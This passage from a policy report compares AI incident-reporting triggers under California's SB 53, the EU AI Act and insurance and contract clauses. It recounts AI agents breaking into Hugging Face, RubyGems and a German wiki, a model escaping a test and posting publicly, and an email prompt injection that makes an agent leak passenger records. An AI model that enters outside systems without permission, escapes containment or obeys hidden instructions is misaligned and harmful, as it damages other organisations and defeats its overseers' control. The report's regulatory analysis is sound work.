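The word "could" causes the opposite problem. Developers run hacking tests to find out what their models could do to a real target. If every successful test were reportable, the state would receive many routine results, and the few real break-ins would be harder to notice.

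A trigger based on what an agent did to a real system would avoid much of this:

> A critical safety incident includes any event in which a frontier model, acting outside the limits its operator set, enters, alters or disrupts another organisation's computer systems without that organisation's permission, whether or not harm results.

This covers the Hugging Face break-in, the hospital and a customer's agent that goes beyond its instructions. It leaves out the test against an invented company. It would also leave out the model that escaped and posted on a public website, so a state that wanted reports of escapes would need a separate near-miss category. The theft of weights would also need its own trigger, such as the one in the July 2025 draft.

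The main risk is too many reports about released agents. An agent that ignores a website's rule against automated visitors might technically qualify, and millions of people use agents. A state could let developers combine minor cases in a quarterly summary and reserve the 72-hour deadline for cases where an agent got past a password or another access control.

### Amendments and triage

OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether any change could pass in time. Cal OES can't widen the definition itself. It can accept a federal reporting standard that is equivalent to or stricter than California's, but a developer would have to choose to follow it.

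In November, California still had work to do on incident reporting, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The report calls on the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also counts triage, the sorting of incident information by importance and urgency, among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Since working on the report, one of the writers has joined Cal OES and another Anthropic.

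Triage can't make up for a narrow reporting trigger, because officials can only sort the reports they receive. In California, reports from the public could help. The portal run by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center accepts confidential reports from members of the public as well as developers. The law requires Cal OES to review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

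Hugging Face detected the attack days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so a report from Hugging Face's staff could have been the state's earliest warning. It would therefore be sensible for Cal OES to move any outside report from an organisation that an AI agent has attacked to the front of the queue, and to ask developers whether the agent was theirs.

Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries could reveal a weakness before it leads to an incident, but they give the company's own view of its risks and needn't describe particular events.

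The first public evidence of how the system is working should be Cal OES's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, due on 1 January 2027 according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report will contain only anonymised totals, and the underlying incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

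On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He said the company's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Neither allegation depends on whether the break-in was a critical safety incident.

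Other officials had also found ways to act that didn't depend on the reporting threshold. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion. In their letter, published by MLex (2026), they said the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. SB 53 also imposes duties that apply even without an incident. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control.

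A lawsuit can uncover facts that a short incident report would leave out. Calvin told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when, and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine the company's response. A court can order OpenAI to hand over relevant documents.

But a lawsuit gives poor early warning. Bonta filed his four months after the attack, when Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed similar incidents. The suit could also make the next company more reluctant to report an incident, because much of what the public knows about this break-in comes from OpenAI's own disclosures and from investigators it let in. A clear duty to report would at least make staying silent legally risky too.

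## The European Union's "serious incident" rules

California did not require a report of the Hugging Face break-in, but according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable AI models. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers far more kinds of harm than California's. It still leaves out near misses, and OpenAI did not report at least one other episode involving its agents.

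### Four harms and two duties

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes in full:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
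- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition sets no minimum number of victims or euros, so a single death is enough. Two separate duties rely on it:

| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Article 73 | Article 55(1)(c) |
| **Examples** | Tools that screen job applicants or score borrowers | The models behind ChatGPT and Claude |
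| **Report goes to** | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Deadline in the Act** | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay" |

Some harmful products fall under neither duty. The airline chatbot that gives wrong answers about fares isn't high-risk. A companion chatbot generally isn't either, so if a user dies after months of conversation, the Act requires a report only if the underlying model is large enough to count as a systemic risk. A small company that runs its own modest model may not have to report the death under the Act.

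### The deadlines in Article 73

The text of the article, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces it, tells a provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It also sets outer limits, which run from when the provider (or, in some cases, the business using the system) becomes aware of the serious incident:

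| Type of incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several member states | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A power failure has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, which makes sense because an infrastructure failure can spread while officials wait. For a death, a suspected link to the AI system is enough to require an immediate report.

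The rules are less clear about when the deadline starts than about how long it is. Suppose a provider learns on 1 March that someone has died while its system was in use, and its engineers first find signs of a link on 20 March. If the deadline runs from the news of the death, the report is due on 11 March. But an event is a serious incident only if the AI led to the harm, so the provider could argue that it didn't become aware of one until 20 March and had until 30 March to report it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the rules the second way, with the deadlines running once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established at least a reasonable likelihood of a link. Under that reading, a provider can gain time by investigating slowly, although the duty to report immediately limits the benefit.

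The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must investigate without delay, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This restriction on changes protects evidence that the company often controls, as the Ford crashes showed. Once notified, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

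### The Commission's draft guidance

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft, with a reporting template, on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). DLA Piper explains that the draft was partly meant to clarify terms that the Act leaves vague or undefined and that companies had widely criticised.

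The draft uses "malfunctioning" broadly, with examples that include misclassifications, a significant drop in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. A system can therefore malfunction while still running, as a screening tool would if it misclassified people.

To explain "indirectly", the draft describes an AI system that misreads a medical scan, leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment, which harms the patient. This still counts as an incident even though a person made the treatment decision. The definition is therefore much closer to requiring that the AI materially contributed to the harm than to requiring that it was the only cause. This matters because so many high-risk systems only advise people.

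Yet the provider of that system might not have to report the patient's injury under Article 73. For AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, the article requires notification only of fundamental rights infringements, because medical device law has its own rules for reporting injuries. A similar limit applies to providers of some other high-risk systems if they already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law. These limits avoid duplicate reports, but they also mean that Article 73 notifications will leave out most harm from medical AI.

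In the draft, "serious harm" to health includes life-threatening illness, impairment of the body and conditions that require a hospital stay. For property, Taylor Wessing reports that the assessment considers how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is. For the environment, the draft refers to existing EU directives. These tests are all harder to apply than a threshold in euros, though the health test at least relies on facts that hospitals record.

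Fundamental rights are the hardest category because the Act, read literally, would make one unlawful decision about one person a serious incident. The draft narrows this to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, and gives the example of a recruitment tool that discriminates by ethnicity or gender.

For example, the tool that wrongly rejected 1,000 applicants rejected 700 of them because of career breaks. Women take career breaks more often than men, so the fault could amount to indirect sex discrimination. The tool rejected the other 300 because it misread two-column CVs, which probably breaches no law that protects fundamental rights. Only the first 700 might therefore count, even though all 1,000 lost the same chance of a job. The provider would still have to decide whether 700 people make up a "large scale".

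An early legal commentary, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, had asked how anyone could assess the threshold of seriousness uniformly. The draft answers this question better for health than for rights. For rights, a measurable proxy, such as a gap in acceptance rates, would help.

Summaries of the draft can misstate the Act's definition. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes a serious incident as one in which a high-risk system "causes or may cause" the listed harms. The words "may cause" are not in the Act's definition, and adding them would make every near miss reportable.

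The consultation on the draft closed on 7 November 2025. Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission's page still has only the draft. Until the Commission publishes a final version, a provider can use the draft as evidence of how the Commission reads the Act, but shouldn't treat its narrower tests as settled.

### What applies now

In 2026, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, postponed the rules for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives the same new date for the duty of some users to assess those systems' effect on fundamental rights.

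The effect on Article 73 is less obvious. The postponed rules set out which systems are high-risk and how companies must build them. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, so the reporting duty seems to be formally in force. But it covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that put the hiring tool in that category don't apply yet. Mandatory reporting for Annex III systems therefore probably begins in December 2027. A provider that discovers a death before then would still be wise to report it, because the legal position is uncertain and other laws may require a report.

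The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025 and was not postponed, though older models have a transition period. The AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini, the office can, among other things, demand information, evaluate models and, in serious cases, have a provider withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

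### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

Because Article 55 gives no number of days, the deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show how they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Under Commitment 9, the deadline for the first report depends on what the model led to, and runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

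| Outcome | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying out of a model, by a thief or by the model itself | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also keep the relevant records for at least five years, whereas some developers normally store conversations for only 30 days.

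The five-day category doesn't match any of the four harms in the Act. It is also the biggest difference from California's rules, because under the Code the theft of a model is reportable even if nobody is hurt. However, a voluntary code can't amend a law, so a company could argue that a breach is a serious incident only if it also leads to one of the four harms. The Commission could remove that argument by explaining in its guidance how the two definitions relate.

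In November 2025, the Commission published a separate template for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies a little less reluctant to report doubtful cases, though it doesn't give them immunity.

### Does a break-in during a test qualify?

The main obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the break-in probably fell outside the reporting rules for this reason. The model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, while the duties in Article 55 apply to models on the market. He calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

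One reply is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the incident involved Hugging Face's actual servers. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and this incident was unplanned. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the provision applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test, and that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether the Act needs an update.

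The second reply is stronger. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. The exemption covers only testing before a model reaches the market, so it seems unlikely to protect OpenAI's use of a released model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also conclude that the break-in was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. The same attack would have been much easier to exclude from reporting if OpenAI had used only unreleased models.

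To be reportable, the break-in must also have led to a listed harm. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. The break-in may have caused serious harm to property, and it may have breached data protection law if the agents reached personal data. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits best. The break-in was probably reportable, and OpenAI was right to notify the AI Office, even if a lawyer could have argued against it.

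### RubyGems and the German wiki

Two earlier episodes are harder to classify. In May 2026, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and, according to independent security researchers, tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim. In the other episode, agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

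| Event | Closest category | Main doubt | Reported to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Serious cybersecurity breach | The testing exemption | Yes |
| RubyGems | Serious cybersecurity breach | Whether the agents tried to exploit the flaw, and whether an attempt is enough | No, as of 18 September |
| German wiki | Serious harm to property | Whether unwanted posts on a dormant site are serious | Probably not |

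Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case to the Commission. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover of a German website* (2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, speaking about the wiki, as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, took this to mean a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki. Euractiv's account is later and distinguishes between the two events, so Regnier may have meant the report about the break-in.

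Whichever account is right, Hennis makes a good case that the wiki doesn't clearly meet the definition. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account identifies a breach of fundamental rights law. Constantin likewise concludes that it falls under neither the Code's deadlines for security breaches nor those for serious harm. Yet two months before the Hugging Face attack, agents wrote thousands of posts on a site their developer didn't control, and a regulator would want to know about that kind of warning.

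Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, because it reported only the most serious known case. The wording allows this reading, so outsiders can learn little from the absence of a report, as in California.

### The Commission asks for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

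The Commission's tone hardened in September, when Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, the Commission confirmed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, says the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the inquiry a test of the rules and raised the same doubt about models that escape from testing.

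The Commission made a further request in November. According to a report Uuk cites, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

If the reporting duty were effective, the Commission would already have known roughly how many incidents had happened and where. It had to ask the first two questions, which suggests that too few incidents are reported because of the definition or the way companies apply it. But the Commission had the power to ask, and the companies had to take its questions seriously. California's emergency office has no comparable role under SB 53.

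Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing the replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month. An investigation could produce the first official answer on whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

### Broad on harm, weak on warning

The EU's definition should miss fewer harmful events than California's. It covers a single death, an unlawful hiring tool and a wrong diagnosis that a doctor acted on, even without a catastrophe or a loss of control. But whether an event qualifies can be uncertain, because words such as "serious" and "indirectly" require judgement, like the soft triggers in catastrophe bonds. The company with the most to lose makes that judgement first. Fines do more to discourage companies from hiding clear cases than borderline ones.

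Even a generous reading of the "serious incident" definition doesn't cover near misses. This fits poorly with the purposes of the draft guidance, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists as early warning for authorities, accountability, timely correction and transparency. Reports of harm serve the last three well, but they can give early warning only of further incidents, after the first has already caused harm.

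The Code partly fills this gap inside companies. Hennis points out that signatories must reassess their safety frameworks when serious incidents or near misses suggest that risks are no longer acceptable, and must consider near misses when they identify risks. So the largest developers should already be tracking near misses. Asking them to send the AI Office a short notice about the most dangerous ones would add little work, and the Commission could add this to the Code while legislators consider whether to change the Act.

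The testing exemption needs a clearer limit too. Küsters proposes that the Commission explain, through the Code or guidance, how companies should report serious incidents that arise before release. The simplest rule would end the exemption when a model under test enters or alters a computer system outside the test without permission. Developers could still run dangerous experiments in isolation without reporting each result, and it would no longer matter whether one of the models was on sale.

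## Writing incident triggers into insurance policies and contracts

For years, most business insurance policies covered losses from AI without mentioning it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that general liability, professional liability and cyber policies covered these losses because they didn't exclude AI, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". Insurers are now naming AI in their policies, partly because one faulty system can produce thousands of claims at once. Lyons gives the example of an AI camera system on a production line that passes an entire run of defective goods. Whether insurers exclude AI or cover it, they have to define what counts as an AI failure, and that definition determines who bears the loss.

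### Exclusions for generative AI

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers base their policies on. Its form for finished products and completed work, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses". According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a broader form, CG 40 47, also excludes personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, and a third form excludes only personal and advertising injury.

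The form sets no minimum for how much generative AI must contribute to an injury. Suppose a builder asks a chatbot how many brackets a balcony needs and does the rest of the job without AI. The balcony falls and injures a guest, and investigators find too few brackets and screws of the wrong size. The insurer can still argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the same concern about contractors who use AI for a single estimate.

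An insurance exclusion that covers any incident loosely linked to AI can leave the builder without cover for what is mostly an ordinary accident. An equally loose definition in a reporting law only gives a company some extra paperwork.

The definition of generative AI is also loose. A tool that only approves or refuses refunds creates no text or images, but an insurer could call its decision a "response". Other exclusions reach further still:

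| Exclusion | Which AI | Link to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **ISO's CG 40 47** | Generative AI, whoever used it | The injury or damage arose out of the AI |
| **A policy quoted by the law firm Haynes Boone** | Generative AI that the policyholder used | The claim is "in any way involving" its actual or alleged use |
| **Berkley's "absolute" exclusion** | AI in general, whoever used it | The claim arose from its actual or alleged use, deployment or development |

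National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* explains that the insurer Berkley wrote its exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. Because the exclusion includes the word "alleged", an accusation may be enough to trigger it. If a client wrongly accuses an accountant of using a chatbot, that alone could threaten the accountant's cover.

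Under these exclusions, the insurer's claims staff first decide whether AI was involved, without measuring anything. If the policyholder sues, a court decides. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin says that no leading case yet shows how courts will read the exclusions.

It is also unclear how many businesses the exclusions affect. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, cites a count by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, which found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Rosanes adds that Chubb, Travelers and AIG were among the large insurers that had filed exclusions by April. The count doesn't establish the claim in the article's title, because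 a filing lets an insurer use a form in a state but doesn't show how many policies contain it. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at ISO's parent company, Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

Lam defends the exclusions on the grounds that underwriters who can't exclude a new risk might refuse to insure the business at all. That is a reasonable argument for having an exclusion, but the exclusion doesn't need such a loose link between the AI's output and the injury. It could be limited to injuries caused mainly by the AI's output, although the insurer would then have to investigate the cause.

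### Cover written for AI liability

A few specialist insurers sell the cover that others are removing. Armilla (2025), an agency that underwrites AI insurance on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a liability policy in April 2025. The policy pays legal costs and liabilities when an AI system's failure to perform as intended, such as a serious error or a made-up answer, leads to damages.

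The wording has since become more detailed. FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M as Traditional Insurers Retreat* (2026) lists six kinds of failure, including model errors, harmful outputs, leaks of private data and mistakes by AI agents, such as misusing a tool. Listing agent mistakes separately is useful because an agent can do damage without making a false statement.

If an airline never wrote down what its chatbot should tell customers about refunds, the airline and its insurer can disagree about whether a generous answer means the chatbot failed to work "as intended." Buyers can avoid some of these disputes by attaching the system's written specification to the policy.

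Liability insurance generally applies when someone outside the company makes a claim against it. The customer who lost $600 because of a false answer could make one, and the insurer would then assess what the airline owed her. If the same chatbot issued $50,000 in unnecessary refunds, no outsider would have lost anything, and the airline would bear the loss.

Insurers also choose which companies they will cover. Big "I" describes plans by another specialist, Testudo, to insure businesses that use generative AI bought from others, but not yet the developers and vendors who sell it. The airline could buy that policy, but its chatbot supplier could not yet do so.

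One event can also fall under several policies. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email, and the airline's AI agent obeys them and sends out passengers' records. The cyber insurer could call this an AI failure, and the AI insurer could call it a cyberattack. A guide from the insurer Chubb lists cyber, crime, professional liability, media and directors' cover among the policies that an AI incident may trigger. Chaucer and Armilla offer a package with pre-agreed rules for dividing such losses. Losses caused by a breach go to Chaucer's cyber cover first, and AI-specific liability goes to Armilla's policy. For buyers without such rules, Armilla's *AI Insurance* (2026) sensibly advises asking in writing who decides whether AI caused a loss.

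### Performance guarantees

The third type of product defines its trigger by a measurement instead of the word "failure". The reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 under the name aiSure. In Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger*, Berger describes two possible triggers: a single error, such as a fraud the software missed, or an error rate that exceeds an agreed limit, whatever the reason.

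The insurer Mosaic sells a version with up to €15 million of cover per policy. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives examples of thresholds the policy might use: a valuation within 10% of a property's final sale price, 95% of factory defects detected, or 98% of fraudulent transactions caught. The parties use existing data to compare the model's predictions with what happened. The customer doesn't have to show that anyone was negligent.

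Measurements can be late or incomplete. A house's sale price may not be known for months after the valuation. Frauds that nobody discovers aren't counted as misses, so a detection rate calculated from known frauds will be too high.

Insurance Edge's *Mosaic Teams Up With Munich Re on Cyber Cover* (2026) quotes Mosaic's description of the structure as "parametric-like". A measurement triggers the cover, but the loss determines the payment. Mosaic says in Business Insurance's *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage* that the cover is indemnity-based, and Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a payout "amounting to the losses incurred" when an insured model misses a fraud.

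The same product can still be parametric for the supplier's customer. Suppose a supplier promises an airline $50,000 for every month in which the supplier's software performs below a threshold, and buys insurance against having to pay. In such a month, the airline receives the money without proving any loss, and the supplier then shows its insurer that it owed the payment. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describe this arrangement, in which the insurer covers an AI provider's penalty payments.

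Munich Re also covers companies against errors in AI they use themselves. Munich Re's *aiSelf* gives the example of a bank that replaces its property valuers with software, and says the insurer pays if the AI makes a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". This test is much less objective than an error rate. Two human valuers can disagree by 10% about the same house, so the policy would need to say how the parties establish what a valuer would have done.

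### A warranty that comes close to parametric

The product closest to parametric insurance is a warranty Armilla offered in 2024. One80 Intermediaries' *Brokers' Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a "parametric payout" if a model doesn't perform at the agreed level. Armilla first tests the model and records the agreed metrics. A customer who thinks the model has fallen short notifies the supplier, waits for a repair period to pass, and then sends Armilla the data and model version needed to reproduce the result. The listed evidence doesn't include proof of the customer's loss, and payment follows a schedule.

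One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) limits recovery to the model's annual cost and sets the premium at 3% to 5% of the subscription. For a model that costs $200,000 a year, the premium would be $6,000 to $10,000, plus an assessment fee of $10,000 to $20,000. The customer could recover at most $200,000, equivalent to a refund of the year's subscription, even if the model's mistakes cost it $2 million.

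The warranty's exclusions also weaken the trigger. It doesn't apply if the supplier changes the model in a way that alters its performance, or if the customer's data is inaccurate or incomplete compared with the test data. Yet Berger says the losses Munich Re has seen came from statistical randomness or a change in the underlying data. An exclusion for changed data could therefore remove one of the main reasons to buy the cover.

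Armilla tests the model, issues the warranty and validates the claims itself. An independent tester would make the result easier to trust, as the calculation agent does for a catastrophe bond.

Later versions are less parametric. Armilla (2025) announced a warranty for the lending-software company MKIII that November, saying that accuracy below a verified threshold would trigger compensation for "verified losses". The customer therefore needs both a failed measurement and proof of a loss.

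| Product | Trigger | Who decides or measures | Left out | Proven loss needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO exclusion** | Injury or damage arising out of generative AI | The insurer, then a court | The exclusion removes cover and pays nothing | Yes, for the policy that contains it |
| **AI liability cover** | AI fails to perform as intended and an outsider claims damages | The insurer, then a court | Most of the company's own losses | Yes |
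| **aiSure guarantee** | A single error, or an error rate past a limit | The parties, from data on outcomes | Outages and data breaches, in Mosaic's version | Yes, though a fixed penalty can count as the loss |
| **Armilla's 2024 warranty** | Performance below the tested level | Armilla | Changed models, unsuitable data, outages and cyberattacks | Apparently not |
| **MKIII warranty** | Accuracy below a verified threshold | Armilla verifies the threshold | Losses that nobody can verify | Yes |

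Truly parametric cover for AI failures is therefore still rare. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, says some insurers are experimenting with preset payments for specific AI failures. Preset payments suit failures with fairly predictable costs, such as extra work for support staff, but they suit medical errors much less well because the harm can range from a delay to a death.

### An index and a layoff notice

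A proposed insurance policy for workers who lose their jobs to AI shows how a double trigger can avoid arguments about cause. Artemis' *Artificial intelligence taken your job?* describes the policy, from a startup named Singularity. First, Singularity's own index of AI displacement, which it builds from company filings, earnings calls, official statistics and market signals, must rise above an agreed threshold. Second, a notice must show that the policyholder lost their job involuntarily.

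The policy would pay up to half of the worker's net pay for 3, 6 or 12 months. Someone who takes home $4,000 a month and chooses six months could receive up to $12,000. The layoff notice is evidence of a loss, so the policy isn't purely parametric, but nobody has to prove that AI caused the layoff.

| | Index above the threshold | Index below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **AI replaced the worker** | Correct payment | Missed event: the employer automated early, before the index rose |
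| **The employer lost a big customer** | False trigger: the policy pays for an ordinary layoff | Correct non-payment |

Requiring a layoff notice prevents payments to people who still have jobs, but it doesn't distinguish between the two rows. The policy also wouldn't cover a freelancer whose clients stop hiring them, since no employer would issue a notice.

Singularity both sells the policy and calculates the index. It says it will publish the index's weightings and updates, which would help customers notice a change that favors the company. A fixed formula, calculated by an outside party, would protect them better. Singularity had not yet named the insurers that would back the policy, so there are no claims to judge it by.

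### The parts of an incident clause

An AI supplier and its customer can write their own trigger into a contract, with or without insurance. Suppose an airline buys a tool that decides 20,000 refund requests a month, and the supplier promises that 95% of the decisions will be correct. A wrong decision costs the airline $50 on average. If accuracy fell to 90%, the tool would make about 1,000 extra errors a month, at a cost of $50,000, so the parties choose that sum as the remedy. The clause needs eight parts:

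| Part | Example for the refund tool |
|---|---|
| **Covered system and version** | Version 3.2, and every later version that the supplier puts into use |
| **Indicator** | The share of decisions that follow the airline's written refund policy |
| **Data source** | 400 decisions a month, which an outside auditor picks at random and checks |
| **Threshold** | Measured accuracy below 92.8%, which means 29 or more errors |
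| **Notice period** | The auditor tells both sides by the 10th of the next month, and the airline has 30 days to claim |
| **Remedy** | $50,000 for each month below the threshold, and a right to cancel after three such months in a year |
| **Dispute route** | A second auditor, named in the contract, rechecks the disputed cases and makes a final decision |
| **Exclusions** | Requests that the refund policy doesn't address, and months in which an attacker altered the tool |

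Covering later versions is important because, if the clause followed Armilla's 2024 warranty, an update that lowered the tool's accuracy could end the guarantee just when the airline needed it. The supplier can protect itself by testing each update on a fixed set of past cases before release, though this will slow down some updates.

The auditor needs access to every decision, including those the tool later reversed, because a supplier that chose the sample could leave out the hardest cases. The airline has the opposite incentive, since it receives the $50,000. Neither side should therefore be able to change the refund policy during the month and apply the new version to old decisions.

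Repair periods can also weaken a remedy. If the airline had to give the supplier 60 days to fix the tool before claiming, a fall to 90% would produce about 2,000 extra errors in the meantime. The example avoids this by requiring payment for every month below the threshold, however quickly the supplier responds. In exchange, a supplier might reasonably ask for a lower payment in the first month.

Exclusions should depend on facts that somebody can check. An exclusion for "unusual data" would let the supplier dispute almost any bad month, because customers' requests change all the time. An exclusion that applies when "more than 30% of requests concern flights cancelled by the same storm" is narrower, and the parties can check it against the airline's booking records.

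The supplier should compare the clause with its insurance before signing. Armilla's *AI Insurance* warns that many promises about AI performance fall under a standard exclusion for contractual liability in technology companies' professional policies. The supplier could then owe the airline $50,000 a month with no cover. Even a performance guarantee can leave a gap if its sample, threshold or list of exclusions differs from the contract's. The simplest solution is for the policy to use the contract's measurement. The clause should also state that a payment, or the lack of one, doesn't affect any legal duty to report an incident.

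### Setting the accuracy threshold

It may seem natural to set the trigger at 95%, since that is what the supplier promised. But the auditor checks only 400 of the 20,000 decisions, and some samples contain more errors than others by chance. If the tool's true accuracy is 95%, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) ≈ 0.011, or about 1.1 percentage points.

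Roughly half the samples would therefore fall below 95% even if the supplier kept its promise. The supplier would pay for bad luck, and would probably add the cost to its price. The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* lists a chance event and a measurable loss among the conditions for an insurable risk. A payment due every second month might still meet those conditions, but it would be closer to a routine expense than to insurance.

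A threshold of 92.8% is two standard errors lower. By the usual bell-curve approximation, it fires in about 2.5% of the months in which the tool is truly 95% accurate, and it catches a fall to 90% about 97% of the time. Exact figures differ slightly because the auditor counts whole errors:

| True accuracy | Chance of firing with a trigger below 95% | Chance of firing with a trigger below 92.8% |
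|---|---|---|
| **95%** (promise kept) | 44% | 3% |
| **94%** | 77% | 17% |
| **93%** | 93% | 45% |
| **90%** | Over 99% | 98% |

A supplier that kept its promise all year would still pay about $265,000 on average with the higher threshold, but about $18,000 with the lower one. The lower threshold protects the airline less, because in more than half of all months it misses a fall to 93%, which means 40% more errors than the supplier promised.

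With a 3% monthly error rate, the chance of at least one false trigger over 12 good months is about 31%. The parties could require two bad months in a row, which would reduce the chance to about 1% a year. They would still catch a lasting fall to 90% within two months about 95% of the time, but the airline would wait at least a month longer for its money.

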